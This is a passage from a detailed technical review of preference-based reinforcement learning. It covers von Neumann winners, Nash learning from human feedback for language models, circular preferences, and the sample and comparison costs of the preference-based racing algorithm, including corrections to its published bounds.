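Proposition 5 adds two conditions. The set of parameters must be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The transition probabilities, as functions of the parameters, must be uniformly quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if, on the segment between any two points, it never falls below the lower of its values at those points. "Uniformly" means that, for any two parameter settings, one of them gives a probability no higher than the other's for every transition.

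The authors call this condition "quite strong", but it makes the proposition trivial. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to one, so making one transition more likely must make another less likely, which the condition forbids. For example, if a change in the parameters raises the chance that a tumour shrinks from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance that it does not shrink falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The condition can therefore hold only if all policies have identical transition probabilities. Since the judge ignores actions, all policies then tie, and every one is a Condorcet winner.

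The article therefore does not establish when a single best policy exists in a problem where the choice of policy matters. Cases where preferences cannot be circular, such as symmetric outcome distributions, are more useful. In those cases, a policy with the highest average, if one exists, is also a Condorcet winner.

### The von Neumann winner

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) called the randomised best option the von Neumann winner. In their version of the dueling bandit problem, the program receives context, such as information about a web user, and then picks two actions, such as two rankings of search results. It then receives feedback on which one the user prefers. A policy maps contexts to actions, and one policy beats another if its actions win more often across contexts.

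John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the mixture exists. Dudík and colleagues gave three algorithms for finding it, which the 2014 article had not attempted. The simplest runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other. Its regret is how far the best fixed policy would have beaten the actions chosen. With K actions, N policies and T rounds, this grows roughly as √(K · T · ln N), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm's time and memory grow in proportion to N, which is impractical for large policy classes. The other two need time and memory that grow only with ln N, but they require a procedure that finds the policy with the lowest total loss for any given set of losses.

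The paper's main argument against Copeland scores is the effect of copies described earlier, which the von Neumann winner avoids. If the slightly worse copy of A joins the group, the equal mixture of A, B and C beats the copy with probability 5/9 and is still best. The paper also gives an example with five options where the Copeland score, the sum of expectations and the random walk all rank the fourth option highest. The von Neumann winner mixes the first three equally and narrowly beats the fourth.

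Such conflicts were rare in their data. They sampled over a million groups from 136 functions for ranking search results, with simulated users as judges. In over 99.9 percent of cases, the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner. It never included more than five options, and usually included one or three. But the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the groups grew.

Dudík and colleagues seem to have reached the idea independently. They cite a survey of bandit methods by Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, but not the 2014 article or Kreweras.

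### Nash learning with language models

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first applying the game to learning from human feedback, although Proposition 4 had described the same goal nine years earlier. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies it to training large language models. Given two answers to the same prompt, a preference model trained on human comparisons estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The aim is a language model whose answers no other model's answers beat on average. A language model samples its answers at random, so a single network can represent a mixture, which the fixed policies in PB-EDPS cannot do.

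Munos and colleagues add a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from a reference model. This gives the game exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Form an opponent by blending the current model's answer probabilities with the reference model's.
2. Make answers that tend to beat this opponent more likely, without moving far from the blend.

After T steps, the distance between the equilibrium and the current model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Many older methods guarantee this kind of convergence only for an average of all past policies, and storing many copies of a large language model would take a lot of storage. The proof covers policies written out as tables of probabilities but not neural networks. The penalty also changes the goal, because the equilibrium of the penalised game can lose to a model far from the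 reference.

In an experiment on summarising text, another language model compared 14 models in pairs. A version of Nash-MD whose opponent was mostly the current model beat all 13 others. It won 59.8 percent of comparisons against a model trained with a reward model, a function fitted to comparisons that gives each answer a score. Against that same model, a version that played only against itself won 48.9 percent, and one that trained only against the starting model won 14.8 percent. Munos and colleagues caution that this was not a fair test of the two approaches, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

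The results also contain a small circle. A variant that averages past policies beat the reward-trained model 51.0 percent of the time, the reward-trained model beat pure self-play 51.1 percent of the time, and self-play beat the averaging variant 51.2 percent of the time. Margins this small may be noise, and a model outside the circle beat all the others, so no mixture of policies was needed to choose the best.

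Munos and colleagues cite the 2014 article and an earlier paper by the same group only as work on comparing and ranking policies, and do not credit either with the equilibrium.

### Self-play with whole trajectories

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents self-play preference optimization (SPO), the later method most like PB-EDPS. SPO compares whole trajectories, and its experiments include simulated robots. It runs the current policy, compares the new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones, and uses the share of wins as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. One policy can play both sides because the game is symmetric, so two identical learners would always make the same moves. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of its successive policies approaches the von Neumann winner,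 which they call the minimax winner.

The first test of SPO used three options and three groups of judges. Each group's preferences were consistent, but the pooled preferences were circular. SPO came very close to the exact minimax winner, while a reward model led the policy to settle on a single option. In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and the judge always preferred end positions a little further round a circle. During training, the robot's end position circled repeatedly. This matches the theory on average, but the mixture is spread over all of training, so any single policy kept from it would probably lose to another.

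SPO also matched or beat the reward model when preferences followed a hidden reward and contained no errors. When the researchers flipped some of the judgments at random, SPO kept up on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They suggest that fitting a model helps to average out the noise.

The paper credits Kreweras's contribution to a 1965 volume of seminar proceedings and the work of Dudík and colleagues. It describes the work by Munos and colleagues as concurrent and does not cite the 2014 article.

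### Cheaper comparisons and stronger proofs

Self-play can require many comparisons because each answer's win rate has to be estimated against several opponents. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoid this estimation in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. They draw pairs of answers from the current model, collect a judgment of which is better, and fit the next model directly to the winners and losers. They prove that, with unlimited data, this produces exactly the same model as a standard game-solving step. The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, provided that no answer's probability moves too far from its value under the reference model.

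Zhang and colleagues report win rates of 42.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 37.8 percent on Arena-Hard for a model with eight billion parameters. Both benchmarks use a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline. The model scored well above the reward-based methods they tested, but the theory concerns whether any other model could beat the trained one, and these scores do not show that. Zhang and colleagues credit the game itself to Munos and colleagues.

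Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on the proofs. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed that one algorithm reaches the equilibrium of the original game without adding a penalty term. After an initial phase, its error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The result requires an equilibrium that gives every option some probability. A, B and C meet this condition, but adding policy D breaks it, because the mixture beats D and so gives D no probability. The condition seems unlikely to hold for language models, which can produce countless bad answers.

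Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, found that the simpler methods that learn from their own successive answers may try too few new answers, and that their regret can grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. Adding deliberate exploration fixes this in theory, and one version has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that learned judges that compare answers in pairs can represent circular preferences, but ranking K answers with them takes a number of comparisons proportional to K².

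### How often preferences are circular

This effort is worthwhile only if circles are common. Recent measurements with language models as judges suggest that they are, at least among options of similar quality. In *Close and Sort* (2026), 1,249 of 3,600 sets of majority preferences (35 percent) contained a circle. The share ranged from 22 to 41 percent across nine groups ordered by ability. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found circular judgments by GPT-4-Turbo in all four of its scenarios, and generally found more when the competing models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, was even less consistent.

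Some of these circles are probably due to chance. If three options are exactly equal and coin flips decide the three contests, two of the eight possible results (25 percent) are circles. With four options, 62.5 percent of the possible results contain a circle. A high rate of circles among closely matched options is therefore weak evidence that the underlying preferences are circular.

Another measure is the smallest share of comparisons that must be removed to leave a consistent order. It is at most one half, because either an order or its reverse agrees with at least half of the comparisons. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports 17 percent when language models chose between numbers, 9 percent for cities and 7 percent for names, after combining answers to many differently worded prompts. The share was much higher for some single prompts,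 at about 28 percent for names. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers one explanation. A model may switch between several orderings, each consistent in itself, and pooling its answers then produces circles, as pooling different voters' preferences does.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found circles among language models in 51 of 57 subjects of a knowledge test, which is the most dramatic figure but also the least informative. It treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters, rather than having a judge compare answers, and counted a subject as circular if any set of three measures produced a circle.

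There is less evidence of circular preferences in people. Munos and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both cite Amos Tversky's 1969 study of individual choices, but the circular preferences in Swamy and colleagues' experiments were artificial. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured inconsistency in human ratings. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. This shows that human feedback can be unreliable, but unreliable raters don't necessarily have circular preferences. Developers of reward models often treat circles as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes correcting or down-weighting comparisons that form circles and contradict a trusted reward model. If the circles reflect real preferences, this removes information needed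 to find a von Neumann winner.

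## How does the preference-based race decide which policies to keep?

Ranking candidates by Copeland score requires running the policies to determine which beat which. The preference-based race does this with a limited number of rollouts. Its inputs are the K candidate policies, the number of policies to keep (μ), the maximum number of rollouts per policy (n_max), and the accepted probability of a wrong selection (δ).

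In the journal article, Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe rounds with the following steps, where a "contest" is the question of which of two policies beats the other.

1. Run each policy that is still in an open contest once.
2. For each open contest, estimate the win probability from all the trajectories collected so far.
3. Put an interval around the estimate. If the whole interval lies above or below one half, the contest is settled.
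4. Count every policy's settled wins and losses, and check whether they already put it among the best μ or rule it out.
5. Close the settled contests, and also any contest between two policies whose fate is already certain.

The race ends when no pairs of policies are left to compare or when the number of rollouts reaches the cap. It then ranks the policies by their number of settled wins and keeps the top μ.

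### Estimating a win probability

Suppose that policies X and Y have each had n rollouts. The race compares every trajectory of X with every trajectory of Y, giving n² comparisons, and estimates the win probability as

ŵ(X, Y) = (points won by X) / n²

where a win is worth one point and "neither" is worth half a point. This is the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard tool for testing whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Its average over many repetitions is the true win probability.

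The n² comparisons contain much less information than n² independent ones would, because they reuse the same 2n trajectories. In the circle above, policy A yields 2, 4 or 9, and policy B yields 1, 6 or 8. A rollout of A that yields 9 wins all n of its comparisons, so the last n − 1 add no information. With 30 rollouts of each policy, the 900 comparisons estimate the probability that A beats B about as precisely as 37 independent comparisons would.

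Hoeffding's inequality still applies, with n as the sample size. The comparisons form a square table with X's trajectories as rows and Y's as columns, which splits into n diagonals that wrap around at the edge. Each diagonal uses every trajectory exactly once, so its n comparisons are independent and the inequality bounds the probability of a large error in their average. The estimate is the average of the n diagonal averages, and averaging them does not weaken this bound.

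The interval extends on either side of the estimate by

c = √( ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2n) )

This is the Hoeffding margin of the value-based race with two changes. The range R is 1 because a win probability lies between 0 and 1, and δ is divided by K²n_max, an upper limit on the number of intervals in the race. Estimates for different contests are not independent, since a policy's trajectories are used in all its contests. The correction is still valid because the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each one is wrong.

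### Runs that nobody can rank

Because each policy gets half a point when a comparison favors neither, one policy's estimate also determines the other's, and the program only has to check whether that estimate is above or below one half. The journal article credits the half-point rule to Hemelrijk (1952), in *Note on Wilcoxon's Two-Sample Test When Ties Are Present*.

Incomparable runs cause more trouble for Bernstein bounds, which need an estimate of the variance. When every comparison has a winner, the variance of a single comparison is w(1 − w), where w is the win probability. If the judge answers "neither" in a share q of cases, the variance is w(1 − w) − q/4, so one must also know q. The variance of the whole estimate also depends on how the overlapping comparisons vary together. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore considered it unclear how to apply Bernstein bounds. They added in their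 conclusion that a Bernstein bound exists for statistics of this kind, but that the variance estimate would need its own confidence bound.

*Concentration-based confidence intervals for U-statistics* (2019) now provides part of that tool. It derives confidence intervals for a family of statistics that includes averages over all pairs of observations, and for their variances. However, it works with a single sample, while a contest has two.

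In the ICML paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues give a better reason for using Hoeffding's inequality: Bernstein bounds help only when the possible range is much larger than the variance, which is not the case for scores between 0 and 1. The journal article's policy search uses seven candidates, δ = 0.2 and a cap of 100 rollouts per policy. With these settings, the last term of the Bernstein margin used in the value-based race is larger than the whole Hoeffding margin until a policy has had about 200 rollouts, so even a perfect estimate of the variance would not have helped below the cap.

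### A race between four policies

Suppose a race must pick the best two of four policies, E, F, G and H, with δ = 0.05 and a cap of 100. The margin is then about 2.35/√n, so even a policy that wins every comparison needs 23 rollouts before its interval lies entirely above one half. The table shows invented win probabilities and the number of rollouts per policy needed to settle each contest if the estimates equal the true values.

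| Contest | Win probability of the first policy | Rollouts of each policy needed |
|---|---|---|
| E against H | 0.92 | 32 |
| F against H | 0.90 | 35 |
| E against G | 0.88 | 39 |
| F against G | 0.85 | 46 |
| G against H | 0.60 | 554 |
| E against F | 0.55 | 2,214 |

The race settles E against H first. After 39 rounds, E has two wins and H has two losses, but E's place is not yet certain because G has lost only once and could still match E's two wins. After 46 rounds, G has also lost twice. E and F now have at least two wins each, while G and H can reach at most one, so the race can stop and keep E and F without determining which is better. The two closest contests would have needed far more rollouts than the cap allows, but they cannot change the selection.

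In general, a policy's settled wins are the lowest score it can end up with, and K − 1 minus its settled losses is the highest. A policy i is certain to survive if, for at least K − μ other policies j,

wins(i) > K − 1 − losses(j)

It is certain to be dropped if at least μ other policies are sure to finish above it.

The published tests are stricter. In the ICML paper, wins(i) must exceed K − losses(j) for more than K − μ policies j. When a race chooses two policies out of four, no policy can pass this test until all six contests are settled. The race above would therefore continue to the cap and use 400 rollouts instead of 184. It would still return E and F, which have two settled wins each, while G and H have none.

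The journal article also mistakenly swaps the symbols for settled wins and settled losses but leaves the tests unchanged, so the line labelled "select" identifies policies that lose to most others. This probably did no harm, because the rest of the procedure only checks whether a policy appears on either list, and the final ranking counts wins correctly. The swap also attaches the thresholds K − μ and μ to the wrong tests, but these thresholds differ by at most one when the search keeps half of its candidates, as CMA-ES does by default. A program that followed the printed lines and kept, for example, three policies out of ten could stop too early.

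### The guarantee

According to Theorem 7 in the journal article, the race returns the μ policies with the highest Copeland scores with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds if no win probability equals one half and the cap is large enough to settle every contest.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues argue that exact ties almost never occur in practice. This is reasonable when small changes in the parameters always change the win probability a little, but it can fail in their medical test problem. Two treatments that kill every patient produce only incomparable runs, so their win probability is exactly one half and no number of rollouts can rank them.

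For the cap, the theorem requires that n_max be at least

ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (4Δ²)

for every policy, where Δ is the distance from one half of the win probability in that policy's closest contest. This is too low. Suppose that four policies have a fixed order in which the better one always wins, that δ is 0.05, and that the cap is 15. The formula asks for 10 rollouts, so the condition holds. But the margin after 15 rollouts is still 0.55, so no interval can clear one half even though every estimate is exactly 0 or 1. The race settles nothing and has no basis for its ranking.

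The theorem becomes correct if its value for n is multiplied by eight. An interval that contains the true win probability cannot also contain one half if its full width, 2c, is smaller than Δ, which happens when n exceeds 2 · ln(2K²n_max/δ) / Δ².

The proof's reasoning also supports a guarantee that holds however many contests remain open. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values, and then every settled win and loss is correct. So the probability that the race wrongly declares any policy safe or eliminated is at most δ. This covers the race between E, F, G and H, where the theorem's condition fails because E and F are so close. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel state their guarantee for the value-based race in much the same way.

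Corollary 9 combines the theorem with the earlier result about Copeland scores and the Smith set. Under the same assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the surviving policies include the whole Smith set or, if that set has more than μ members, all come from it.

Neither result covers the order of the survivors. In the race above, E and F have two settled wins each, so the program randomly gives one a weight of 73 percent in the new mean and the other 27 percent. It could break such ties with the win probabilities it has already estimated, but the published procedure does not include this.

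### Three practical adjustments

Busa-Fekete and colleagues adopted three refinements from the value-based race, but these are not equally useful when a race only checks whether an interval contains one half.

The first refinement keeps the best ends found so far, so that intervals never widen. It never changes a decision in a preference-based race, because the lower end only has to pass a fixed point, one half. The highest lower end so far can be above one half only if the lower end was above it in some round, and the race would have settled the contest in that round without the refinement. The refinement does matter in a value-based race, where each policy's interval has to stop overlapping its rivals' intervals, which also move.

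The second refinement lowers the correction K²n_max inside the logarithm as the fate of more policies becomes certain. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel count the intervals as follows, where u_k is the number of undecided policies in round k and t is the current round:

u₁ + u₂ + … + u_{t−1} + (n_max − t + 1) · u_t

The first terms give the number of intervals already computed, and the last gives the maximum number that can still follow. The journal article multiplies a similar sum by K − 1, since each policy is in K − 1 contests, but defines the number in it as the count of policies already selected or discarded. This definition cannot be right, because the count is zero at the start of a race, which would put the logarithm of zero in the formula for the margin. The correction would then grow as policies drop out, when it should shrink. If the number is instead the count of undecided policies, the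 correction starts at K(K − 1)n_max, close to the original K²n_max, and falls from there.

Even the repaired formula barely narrows the margin, because the correction is inside a logarithm and a square root. For example, with seven candidates, a cap of 100 and δ = 0.2, if the race selects or discards three policies in round 40, the correction falls from 4,200 to 3,120 and the margin narrows by 1.4 percent.

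The adaptive cap has a much larger effect. It starts at 3 rollouts and follows the same rule as in the value-based race, except that it changes by a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.5 and can rise to 100 instead of 50.

### When hardly any contest is settled

A starting cap of 3 causes trouble for a race that ranks policies by settled wins. With the settings just mentioned, no interval can exclude one half until a policy has had about 18 rollouts, and the cap does not reach that number until about the tenth generation. Until then, every candidate has zero settled wins, so the published procedure, taken literally, would rank the candidates arbitrarily and the search would drift at random. The value-based race avoids this problem by filling the open places with the candidates that have the best averages so far.

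Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoid the problem in different ways in their other papers. In the ICML paper, they rank the options by how many of their estimated win probabilities are above one half, whether or not the contests are settled. In the workshop paper, they rank by settled wins but start the cap at 40, which is enough to settle very one-sided contests. The program behind the journal article may also have used the estimates, but they do not mention this in the article. This matters because ranking by estimates would give the early search a useful, though unreliable, direction.

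Even after the maximum of 100 rollouts, the race can decide between two policies only if the estimated probability that one beats the other is above about 73 percent or below 27 percent. Late in a search, when the candidates are similar, most estimates will fall between those limits.

Two wins at 71 percent each already rule out circular preferences among three policies, so a race that needs estimates above 73 percent will almost never settle all three contests in such a circle. The choice between Copeland scores and other voting rules therefore probably matters less in practice than how the program treats open contests.

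### Sampling pairs instead of policies

In the ICML version of the race, each draw makes one new comparison between two options instead of running a single policy. The estimated win probability is the average result of that pair's comparisons. This suits the football data, since a match between Munich and Stuttgart doesn't show how either team would have done against Dortmund that day. The margin has the same form, but n is now the number of comparisons of that pair.

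In policy search, by contrast, a trajectory does not depend on an opponent, so the program can store it and compare it with those of every other policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat this as a special case near the end of the ICML paper, where they replace the plain average with the Mann–Whitney statistic. The journal article uses this version as its main algorithm. Using the statistic saves rollouts, but it requires a judge who can answer a very large number of questions about the same trajectories.

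The ICML version also has more flexible rules for choosing what to sample. For the sum of expectations, it adds up the intervals of a policy's contests and stops comparing the policy once its total is clearly high enough to keep it or low enough to reject it. For the random walk ranking, it samples the pair whose uncertainty contributes most to the bound on the ranking's error. The Copeland version may have to keep running a policy even after that policy's own place is certain, because its contest with an undecided rival may determine whether the rival survives.

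### One generation at a time

The guarantee applies to a single race, and each generation starts a new one. The preference-based search used δ = 0.2, the value that worked best in the journal article's tuning of the value-based search. At that setting, the guarantee would allow about ten wrong selections in 50 generations. The actual error rate is probably lower in races that finish, because Hoeffding margins are wide. When a race reaches the cap, the guarantee doesn't cover the places it fills without certainty.

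The search can still succeed with a high error rate, since later generations can correct wrong picks. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest adjusting δ during the search, or accepting survivors that are only approximately the best. Either change would reduce the number of rollouts in each race but might require more generations.

Even perfect selection in every generation would not show that the search converges. Corollary 9 concerns the Smith set of the current candidates, which are all drawn around one mean, and a much better policy may lie elsewhere. The article analyses only a single generation, and its conclusion calls an analysis of the whole search important and difficult future work. Circular preferences add a difficulty that a value-based search does not have. Because the race compares candidates only within a generation, the search could keep moving towards policies that beat their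 neighbours and eventually return to where it started.

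## How many rollouts and comparisons did it need?

The preference-based race requires running the policies and comparing their trajectories. In the policy search experiments, Busa-Fekete and colleagues counted only the rollouts. This made sense because a short programmed rule compared the simulated patients, so each comparison took almost no computation. With a human judge, the comparisons would take far more effort than the rollouts, since the race compares every trajectory of a policy with every trajectory of each rival. In the conclusion of their journal article, the researchers acknowledge that comparisons can take considerable time or effort when a slow simulator or a human expert makes them, and suggest training a model to answer some of them. They do not count the comparisons, but readers can calculate the number from the published formulas and settings.

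### Close contests cost the most

Let Δ be the distance between a contest's true win probability and one half. If the estimate equals the true value, the race settles the contest once the margin is smaller than Δ:

√( ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2n) ) < Δ

Solving for n, the number of rollouts of each policy, gives

n > ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2Δ²)

The number of rollouts therefore grows as 1/Δ², so halving Δ roughly quadruples it. In the ICML paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues use the same expression to bound the expected number of comparisons for a pair. The journal article divides by 4Δ² instead, which is one reason its condition on the cap is too low. Since estimates vary around the true value, the formula gives a typical number of rollouts rather than a guaranteed one.

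The table shows the result for seven policies and δ = 0.2. The cap in each row is just high enough to decide the contest.

| Win probability | Rollouts of each policy | Comparisons between the two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 900 |
| 0.80 | 57 | 3,249 |
| 0.70 | 140 | 19,600 |
| 0.60 | 633 | about 400,000 |
| 0.55 | 2,829 | about 8 million |
| 0.51 | about 88,000 | about 7.7 billion |

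The number of comparisons is the square of the number of rollouts, so it grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/Δ.

A human judge could skip most of these comparisons without weakening the guarantee. If the judge compares each trajectory of X only with the correspondingly numbered trajectory of Y, these n comparisons give the same margin as all n². Making all n² comparisons improves the estimate only moderately. For two equally good policies whose trajectories never tie, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1.5n independent comparisons. The extra comparisons are worth making when a programmed rule can judge them, but hardly worth making when a person has to.

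### Seven policies and a cap of 100

In the journal article's policy search, the cap could grow from 3 to 100 rollouts per policy. If every race runs to its cap and the program rounds the cap down to a whole number, the total number of rollouts for seven policies changes as follows.

| Generation | Cap | Rollouts | Comparisons | Win probability needed to settle a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 189 | impossible |
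| 5 | 7 | 49 | 1,029 | impossible |
| 10 | 22 | 154 | 10,164 | 96% |
| 13 | 43 | 301 | 38,829 | 84% |
| 17 | 100 | 700 | 210,000 | 73% |

No race can settle a contest in the first nine generations, which use a little over 500 of the 10,000 rollouts that the main experiment allowed each search. It is unclear how the program ranked undecided policies. Ranking them by estimates would have produced nine rough but useful updates from these rollouts, but ranking them by settled wins would have produced no useful updates.

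From the 17th generation on, each update of the mean takes up to 700 rollouts. At this rate, a search completes about 26 generations within its 10,000 rollouts and makes about 2.5 million comparisons. At ten seconds per comparison, a person working 40 hours a week would need more than three years to make them all. Comparing trajectories one to one would reduce the number to about 30,000, or roughly two weeks of work. Races that stop early would need fewer comparisons in either case.

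The race needs so many rollouts partly because it checks every contest after every round. Each check is another chance of a false result, so the race has to divide δ among all the checks. If it ran each of the seven policies 100 times and checked the 21 contests once at the end, it could settle contests with win probabilities above 66 percent rather than 73 percent. Checking after every round saves rollouts when some contests are one-sided enough to end early, but few contests are that one-sided late in a search.

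Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2011), in *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, noticed the same problem in value-based races and proposed checking less and less often, for example after 1, 4, 9 and 16 samples of each option. They tested several schedules by searching for the best of ten options, with up to 50,000 samples per option and 100 trials. Checking after every sample did particularly badly, while the schedule of square numbers did best or tied for best. In a preference-based race with a cap of 100, that schedule would reduce the checks from 100 to ten, which would lower the number of rollouts needed to settle a contest by about a fifth, not counting any made while waiting for the next check. Busa-Fekete and colleagues did not use this refinement.

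Hoeffding's inequality is itself cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution of outcomes. With a single check after 100 rollouts, a standard normal approximation would settle contests in which one policy wins at least about 61 percent of the time, but without a strict guarantee.

### Was it cheaper than the value-based race?

When outcomes have numerical values, both kinds of race can choose among the options, so their sample counts can be compared directly. Busa-Fekete and colleagues made this comparison with artificial data in both the ICML paper and the journal article. Each race had to find the best five of ten options, with δ = 0.05 and at most 300 samples per option. A number k from 1 to 10 set the difficulty, with higher values spreading the options further apart. For each k, they generated 1,000 random problems and recorded how many samples each race took on average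 and what share of the true best five it found.

In one test, the options had normal distributions with means drawn between 0 and k/2 and variances between 0 and 1. In another, an option returned 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus a fixed bonus. The bonus was drawn between 0 and k/10 in the journal article and between 0 and k/5 in the ICML paper. The ICML paper also included a test with uniform distributions.

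The preference-based race used significantly fewer samples than the value-based race and was at least as accurate in most cases. Both races needed fewer samples when they adjusted their confidence levels as options dropped out and never let their confidence intervals widen, but the value-based race improved more. The journal article attributes this to the preference-based race having to keep sampling some options even after their selection or rejection is certain.

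The overall saving surprised the authors, who attributed it to the efficiency of the Mann–Whitney statistic, which can estimate a win probability with less variance than an average of the same number of samples. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because both races used Hoeffding margins, which do not depend on the variance, so a more precise estimate does not narrow the interval.

The range R probably matters much more. Normal distributions are unbounded, so the authors assumed R = 8 for the value-based race. With that range, the margin after 300 samples is about 1.1, and the race can separate two options only if their averages differ by about 2.2. For k up to 4, all the true means lie within 2 of each other, so this race will almost always use its whole budget. The preference-based race uses win probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so its range is 1. After 300 samples, it can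 separate two options if one beats the other more than about 65 percent of the time. If the two variances add up to one, a 65 percent win rate corresponds to a difference in means of only 0.4.

The test with bonuses favours the preference-based race even more. Suppose that two options each return 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that one of them has a slightly larger bonus. That option wins if both return the same number or if only it returns 1, so it wins 75 percent of the time, whether its bonus is larger by 0.001 or by 0.9. The number of samples the preference-based race needed therefore hardly changed with k. The value-based race has to measure the difference itself, and after 300 samples it cannot separate means less than about 0.28 apart. With k = 1 in the journal article's version, no two means differ by more than 0.1.

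With other score distributions, the preference-based race loses its advantage or does worse than the value-based race. If every run either succeeds or fails, and one policy's success rate is higher by d, its win probability is one half plus d/2. Both races then need a margin below d/2, the value-based race to separate the two averages and the preference-based race to clear one half, so they need almost the same number of samples. If instead one policy scores 1 in half of its runs and 0.39 in the rest, while another always scores 0.4, the value-based race can separate their averages, 0.695 and 0.4, after about 270 samples of each. The preference-based race can never separate these two policies, because the win probability is exactly one half.

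The last example also shows that one race selects for the highest averages and the other for the highest Copeland scores. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out this difference, and they chose distributions for which the two rankings agree. Their results show that comparing samples in pairs can take few samples when the options differ consistently, but not that it generally takes fewer than averaging. They argue that the preference-based race doesn't need this advantage to be justified, since it is meant for problems without numerical values.

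The ICML paper's Bundesliga test used races to find the best three teams, with δ = 0.1 and caps from 100 to 10,000 matches per pair. It compared them with a version that kept sampling every pair. When the cap was high enough, the races reached about the same accuracy with roughly a tenth as many matches. These savings are more relevant to human judges than those in the artificial tests because they are savings in comparisons.

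### What assumptions about preferences would save

K options form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If the win probabilities can take any values, comparing one pair tells us nothing about the others, so the number of comparisons needed grows with K². In *Online Rank Elicitation for Plackett-Luce*, Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this growth essentially unavoidable. Researchers working on dueling bandits have often avoided it by assuming that the win probabilities are related.

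The survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues describes the assumptions that Yue and colleagues made in 2012, when they introduced the problem. The options have a true order from best to worst. If i is better than j and j is better than k, two conditions hold, where Δ(i, k) is the amount by which i's win probability against k exceeds one half:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: Δ(i, k) is at least as large as both Δ(i, j) and Δ(j, k).
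- Stochastic triangle inequality: Δ(i, k) is at most Δ(i, j) + Δ(j, k).

For example, if i beats j with probability 0.6 and j beats k with probability 0.7, then i must beat k with probability between 0.7 and 0.8, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps one favourite and compares it with all the remaining options. Options that clearly lose to the favourite drop out. If an option clearly beats the favourite, it takes the favourite's place and the old favourite drops out. The algorithm's expected regret, which measures how far the compared options fall short of the best one, grows in proportion to K rather than K². A successor, Beat the Mean, allows transitivity to fail by a factor γ, so that Δ(i, k) only has to be at least 1/γ of the larger of the other two margins. The proven bound on its regret contains γ⁷, so γ = 2 multiplies the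 bound by 128.

Ranking all K options can take many comparisons even under strong assumptions. According to the survey, Falahatgar and colleagues assumed only strong transitivity and found a nearly best option with a number of comparisons proportional to K, but proved that a nearly correct ranking can require a number proportional to K². In their difficult case, one pair has a clear winner and all the other contests are coin flips. Only comparing that pair reveals its order, so an algorithm may have to try almost every pair. Adding the triangle inequality rules out such cases and brings the number of comparisons needed for ranking close to K log K. The difference between finding a single winner and ranking matters for CMA-ES, which needs the best half of its candidates in order.

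Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi assumed instead in 2014 that comparisons come from a Mallows model. This model has a central ranking, and the probability of any other ranking is multiplied by a factor φ < 1 for each pair of options it puts in the opposite order. The higher-ranked of two neighbours in the central ranking therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), and all other contests are at least as one-sided. With φ = 0.5, no contest is closer than 2/3 to 1/3. The algorithm uses the standard sorting method merge sort, but repeats each comparison until the winner is clear. The number of comparisons grows roughly with K log² K for ranking all K options, and with K log K for finding the best one.

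The Plackett–Luce model used by Szörényi and colleagues in 2015 allows contests to be arbitrarily close. Each option has a skill v, and

w(i, j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

If A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent of the time. Their algorithm for finding a nearly best option picks a random option in each round and compares all the others with it once, as in the first step of the sorting method quicksort. It pools the results over many rounds and discards any option that clearly loses to another.

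The researchers tested the algorithm on five, ten and 15 options with artificial comparisons from the Plackett–Luce model. The best option beat the second best two thirds of the time in the easiest setting and 54 percent of the time in the hardest. The algorithm needed fewer comparisons than Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and the Mallows method. The Mallows method came close with five options but was among the worst with 15, because the data did not fit its assumptions and the minimum gap it relies on became very small. When the researchers replaced quicksort with merge sort in their ranking algorithm, its accuracy fell drastically on difficult problems.

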